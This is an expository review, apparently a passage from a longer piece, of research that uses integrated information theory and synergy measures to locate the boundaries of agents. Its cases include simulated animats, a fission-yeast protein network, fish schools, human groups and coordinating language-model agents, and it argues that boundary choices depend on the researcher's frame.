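| Simulated light-seeker with three units | The agent, and the agent with its environment | The calculation, between these two |
| Schools of two to five fish | The whole school, with the best subset in a supplement | The researchers |
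| Groups of people | The whole group | The researchers |
| Groups of ten language-model agents | Every pair and triple, reported as a median | The researchers |

The studies in the first four rows used the 2014 version of integrated information theory, in which Φ also decided the winner.

Albantakis, Hintze and their co-authors studied *animats*, simulated creatures whose brains had two sensors, up to four hidden units and two motors, each either on or off. Blocks fell diagonally towards an animat, which had to move left or right to catch some sizes and avoid others. A sensor responded only to a block directly above it, so an animat usually needed memory to work out a block's size and direction. The researchers evolved the brains for 60,000 generations, 50 separate times for each of four tasks. Then, for every state a brain passed through during its task, they searched all the sets of units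 for the one with the highest Φ.

The winning set of units was never the animat's whole body. The design allowed no feedback into the sensors or out of the motors, and a unit that only sends or only receives cannot belong to an integrated set, so the winning set could contain at most four of the eight units. The animat that did best on the hardest task made the right move in 97.7% of trials, and its winning set contained three hidden units in some states and two in others. This is coherent as a claim about which part of an animat might be conscious, but odd as a claim about what catches the blocks, because it makes the motors part of the environment.

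Some skilled animats had no winning set. In the easiest task, 13 of the 50 evolutionary lines reached perfect scores, and 7 of those had brains with a Φ of 0. A rule that counts only winning sets as agents would miss them. In the hardest task, all eight lines that scored above 90% had integrated brains. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that evolution favors integration when a task demands more memory and the brain has few units, though they add that a brain with a Φ of 0 could in principle solve any task, given enough units and time steps.

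In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017), the acting system is a model of the proteins that control cell division in fission yeast. Each of the nine proteins is present or absent, and activates or inhibits some of the others. One of them, called SK, sends signals but receives none back, so the search covered sets of the other eight. In the state where the cycle comes to rest, five sets had a Φ above 0, and three of these were local maxima:

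| Set | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight proteins | 0.431 |
| Six proteins | 0.001 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 | 0.090 |

The set of three proteins lies inside the set of six, which lies inside the set of eight. Strict exclusion would keep only the set of eight, but Marshall, Kim and their co-authors treat all three sets as meaningful. A separate test supports them on the smallest one. The network has 512 possible states, and 378 of them lead to the resting state. When the researchers held one protein at a time at its resting value, this number rose only for Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1, the three proteins in the smallest set. The set of six is harder to defend because its Φ is barely above 0. It can be a maximum only among similar sets, since the three proteins inside it score far higher.

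The researchers also analyzed a stripped-down network that keeps only the connections needed to run through the normal sequence of states. That network as a whole has a Φ of 0. The full network was a local maximum in all eight states that they could analyze, whereas the largest integrated set in the stripped-down network was a local maximum in only three. Two networks that do the same job can thus have different boundaries, or none. The extra connections help the full network return to its normal course from more starting states. This ability matters for something with a goal, but one could measure it directly, without using integration.

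The largest winning set contains all of the modeled network except SK, but it doesn't match a yeast cell, because the model has no cell membrane. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether, in a fuller model, the membrane would be inside the boundary or would be a helpful background condition.

### A boundary that grows and shrinks

The animats' sensors and motors fell outside the winning set of units partly because the model did not include the world as a unit. An animat's movements change what its sensors pick up, so its motors influence its sensors through the world. Including the world would have closed that loop.

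*Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, a 2018 conference paper by Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, models a sensor, a motor and an environment, each as a single noisy on-off unit. The units form a loop in which the environment influences the sensor, the sensor influences the motor, and the motor influences the environment. The motor also influences the sensor directly, with a strength that the researchers varied. Only two candidate sets of units had integrated information (Φ) above 0: the sensor with the motor (the supposed agent), and all three units together.

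When the direct connection was weak, all three units together had the higher Φ. When it was strong, the agent alone did, because the sensor then responded mainly to the motor and hardly to the environment. At a strength of about 1.1, the winner changed from moment to moment with the state of the system. The researchers propose that this is what agency consists in. On their definition, an agent is a system that can extend its causal boundary to take in part of its environment and then shrink it again. They measure this with

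A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where ΔΦ is the agent's Φ minus the Φ of all three units, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. If the agent leads by 0.1 half the time and trails by 0.1 the other half, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0, so A is 0.1. If it always leads by 0.1, both terms are 0.1 and A is 0.

They then gave the agent the task of spending as much time as possible in whichever of two squares was lit, while the light moved at random. For each of 36 strengths of the connection between agent and environment, they evolved 100 agents for 5,000 generations and examined the best 20. At most strengths, most of these had an A of 0. Most had a positive A only at strengths around 1. Aguilera and colleagues suggest that the task is possible there but not trivial, so an agent has to combine noisy signals over time.

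This definition excludes most of the agents that did best at the task. The measure can also be positive for a system with no goal, as in the first model, where A rises near 1.1. The measure tracks how often the boundary moves.

The idea also fits awkwardly with exclusion. When the set of all three units scores highest, strict exclusion implies that the sensor and motor are no longer a system of their own. But if an agent extends its boundary and later withdraws it, something has to persist throughout, and the obvious candidate is the sensor with the motor. The definition makes better sense if the small system continues to exist inside the large one. When a person uses a stick, for example, the stick may join the system for a while, but the person remains an agent.

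### Groups that researchers chose in advance

The studies of real animals, people and language models measured the integration of groups chosen in advance. Their results show whether a group can score well, but not whether it would score higher than its members.

Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, filmed schools of two to five ayu, a small river fish, for 10 to 15 minutes each. They had three recordings for each size, except for four of the three-fish schools. In the main analysis, a fish counted as on when another fish was within a set distance and inside its field of view. From the recordings they estimated how each pattern of on and off led to the next one 0.05 seconds later, and they assumed that every fish could influence every other. These are the average values of Φ for whole schools:

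| Fish in the school | Φ with a small blind spot behind each fish | Φ with a full field of view |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 1.470 | 0.391 |

The pattern reverses between three fish and four. Simpler measures, such as mutual information between successive states, did not show this break, and neither did a standard computer model of flocking. The researchers link the break to leadership. In schools of four and five with the small blind spot, when exactly one fish was off, it was the fish at the front 94% of the time. With a full field of view, the figures were 13% and 21%. The least damaging cut usually separated that fish from the others.

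The coding makes part of this result likely. If fish cannot see directly behind themselves, the leader will often be off because all the others are behind it. Niizato and colleagues scored the whole school throughout the main analysis, and a supplementary calculation for the highest-scoring subset gave the same pattern. Both analyses took the single fish as the smallest unit, and a high Φ would not show that the four fish had stopped being agents.

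Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, studied 68 groups of four people who had worked through a varied series of tasks. They used records of who was speaking or typing at each step to calculate an earlier, simpler form of integrated information. Groups with higher values did better across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.37, or 0.29 without one borderline data point. In a set of 999 Wikipedia articles, they also found higher values among the editors of better articles. Values rose over six years in samples of 100 machines exchanging data on the Internet.

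They chose the time scale, not the boundary, by maximizing the average score. The score peaked at a delay of about two seconds for people talking face to face and at steps of a tenth of a second for the Internet. They mention exclusion only as a further condition that the theory places on consciousness. When their program returned impossible values or none, they dropped the 5% of members whose activity varied least and tried again. This happened in about a fifth of the Wikipedia cases and two thirds of the Internet ones, so group membership depended partly on numerical stability.

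Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish collective intelligence, which is mostly about solving problems, from collective agency, which requires the group to act as one. Engel and Malone's correlation concerns collective intelligence, and four strangers can be good at remembering pictures together without sharing any goal beyond the session.

Language models allow better-controlled experiments, since a researcher can run the same group hundreds of times. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) put ten GPT-4.1 agents into a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the group's size. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take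 different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received an invented personality, and in the third, they were also told to think about what the others might do. For every pair of agents, Riedl estimated the *synergy*, or complementary information, that their present guesses carried about their next ones. Each group's score was the median over its 45 pairs.

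Synergy was above zero in all three conditions, but this result comes from pooling all the groups, and the evidence for any single group was weak. In a related test of whether the group's error predicts itself better than its members predict it, about 3.5% of groups reached significance, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Triples of agents predicted the group's next error only in the last condition, and there they did no better than the best pair among them. The success rate did not differ significantly between conditions, although groups with both high synergy and high shared information succeeded more often.

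A maximizing rule would have searched the 1,023 possible sets of agents for the best one. It might have found, for example, seven agents who coordinated while the other three did not. Riedl's median is designed to describe a typical pair, so it would hide such a coalition. The results also give no reason to treat the members as mere parts. In many groups, individual agents had distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher or lower than others. These roles were most common in the last condition, where Riedl calls the groups integrated and goal-directed.

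Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply the same approach at several levels. They look for synergy among attention heads (components inside a language model), in groups of agents, and in teams of people and AI systems. An attention head lies inside an agent, which may lie inside a team. Synergy at one level does not rule out synergy at another, and Riedl and Rosas never choose one level over the others.

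None of these group studies intervened to set the members' states. Albantakis notes that such interventions can resolve ambiguities when influence runs both ways, as it does in any conversation.

### Agency relative to a frame of reference

In each of these studies, someone decided what to count as a unit, a state or a group before calculating anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such decisions are unavoidable. They start from a widely used account that gives an agent four properties, and maintain that one can establish each property only after making a choice:

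| Property of an agent | What an observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is distinct from its surroundings | A boundary | A person with a stick, where the stick may be inside or outside |
| It is the source of its own actions | The variables in the causal model | The same system may look like an agent under one list of variables and not under another |
| It has a goal | A principle that separates meaningful goals from empty ones | One could describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill |
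| It adapts | Which changes in behavior count | A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does |

They call the four choices together a *reference frame*. The stick example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. They also illustrate the choice of boundary with a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary can go around the whole network or around only its last few layers. In the second case, the earlier layers are part of the environment. This choice can change important quantities and which policy is optimal.

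If agency is relative to a frame, exclusion is unnecessary. The person and the person with the stick are agents in two different frames, so neither has to rule out the other. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may differ in kind from the other three choices, since drawing it means choosing which system to ask about. Unsurprisingly, different systems get different answers.

Their argument for the stronger claim, that the choices are arbitrary, is incomplete. They show that an observer has to choose a frame, but not that all choices are equally good. They list the search for defensible ways of selecting a frame as future work, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate. They also don't define frames mathematically or prove the main claim. In physics, measurements of speed depend on a frame of reference, but exact rules convert a speed in one frame into a speed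 in another. No comparable rules yet connect judgments about agency made in different frames.

### Where the choice comes back

A supporter of maximizing rules can reply that at least the boundary is not a choice, because the calculation finds it. Marshall, Kim and their co-authors say that their approach "requires no a priori assumptions about what constitutes the borders of an entity". One could add environmental variables or several organisms to the model and let the search find the boundaries. The yeast result gives this reply some support, because the search found the three influential proteins from the network's rules, and a test that did not use Φ identified the same three.

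But the boundary depends on which score the calculation uses. The seven perfect animats with a Φ of 0 had no winner partly because the 2014 rules didn't allow a single unit to win. The 2023 rules do, so a hidden unit that influences itself could now be the winner. Under the 2025 formula, no animat in the study would contain a winner, because the animats' units are deterministic.

Even a single version of integrated information theory can leave the choice of boundary open. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* recalculates Φ for the three yeast proteins and reports 244 values that the 2014 rules permit, from 0 to 0.83, including the published 0.09. A value of 0 would mean that the three proteins aren't integrated at all, while 0.83 would exceed the published 0.431 for the whole network, so under exclusion the three proteins would displace it. The value for the whole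 network is probably not unique either.

Measuring synergy raises the same difficulty. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no way of dividing information into pieces is best for every purpose, so researchers must choose one to suit their data and problem. Their criterion for emergence also requires someone to specify which outcomes are relevant to the task.

The units bring in more choices. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* contains an analysis of one system at several levels of detail, with groups of elements treated as single units:

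| Average number of elements per unit | Φ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.453 |
| 2.75 | 0.080 |
| 11 | 2.333 |

All three are local maxima, while most other groupings gave a Φ of 0. A researcher who started from the middle level could not have found the finest one. Maximizing over levels as well would select the coarsest of the three, but the search would cover only groupings of the elements the researcher listed at the start.

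The fish studies show how much a description can matter in practice. *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis* (Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the researchers' first analysis, sorted schools into four types of group using several new definitions of on and off and six time steps between about 0.04 seconds and 1 second. The sorting worked best at time steps near a fish's reaction time. The researchers also removed each fish's influence on itself from the model, partly to isolate the influence of fish on one another and partly because including it had weakened the match between the least damaging cut and the leader. But that match was one of the findings, so they chose the model partly because it gave the result they expected.

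System size also affects Φ. When Niizato and colleagues switched off all interaction between the simulated fish in their flocking model, Φ was still above 0 and rose as the school grew. It also rose with size in systems whose transition probabilities they generated at random. A large school can therefore have a higher Φ than a small one without being better coordinated. Engel and Malone dealt with this by controlling for the number of editors and by always sampling the same number of machines. A search over boundaries cannot hold size constant, because it has to compare candidates of different sizes.

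Exclusion makes such errors worse. Under maximum entropy goal-directedness, two mice in separate rooms can score higher as a pair than either does alone. A rule that allows overlap would then wrongly count the pair as a third agent, while a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring boundary would count the pair and neither mouse.
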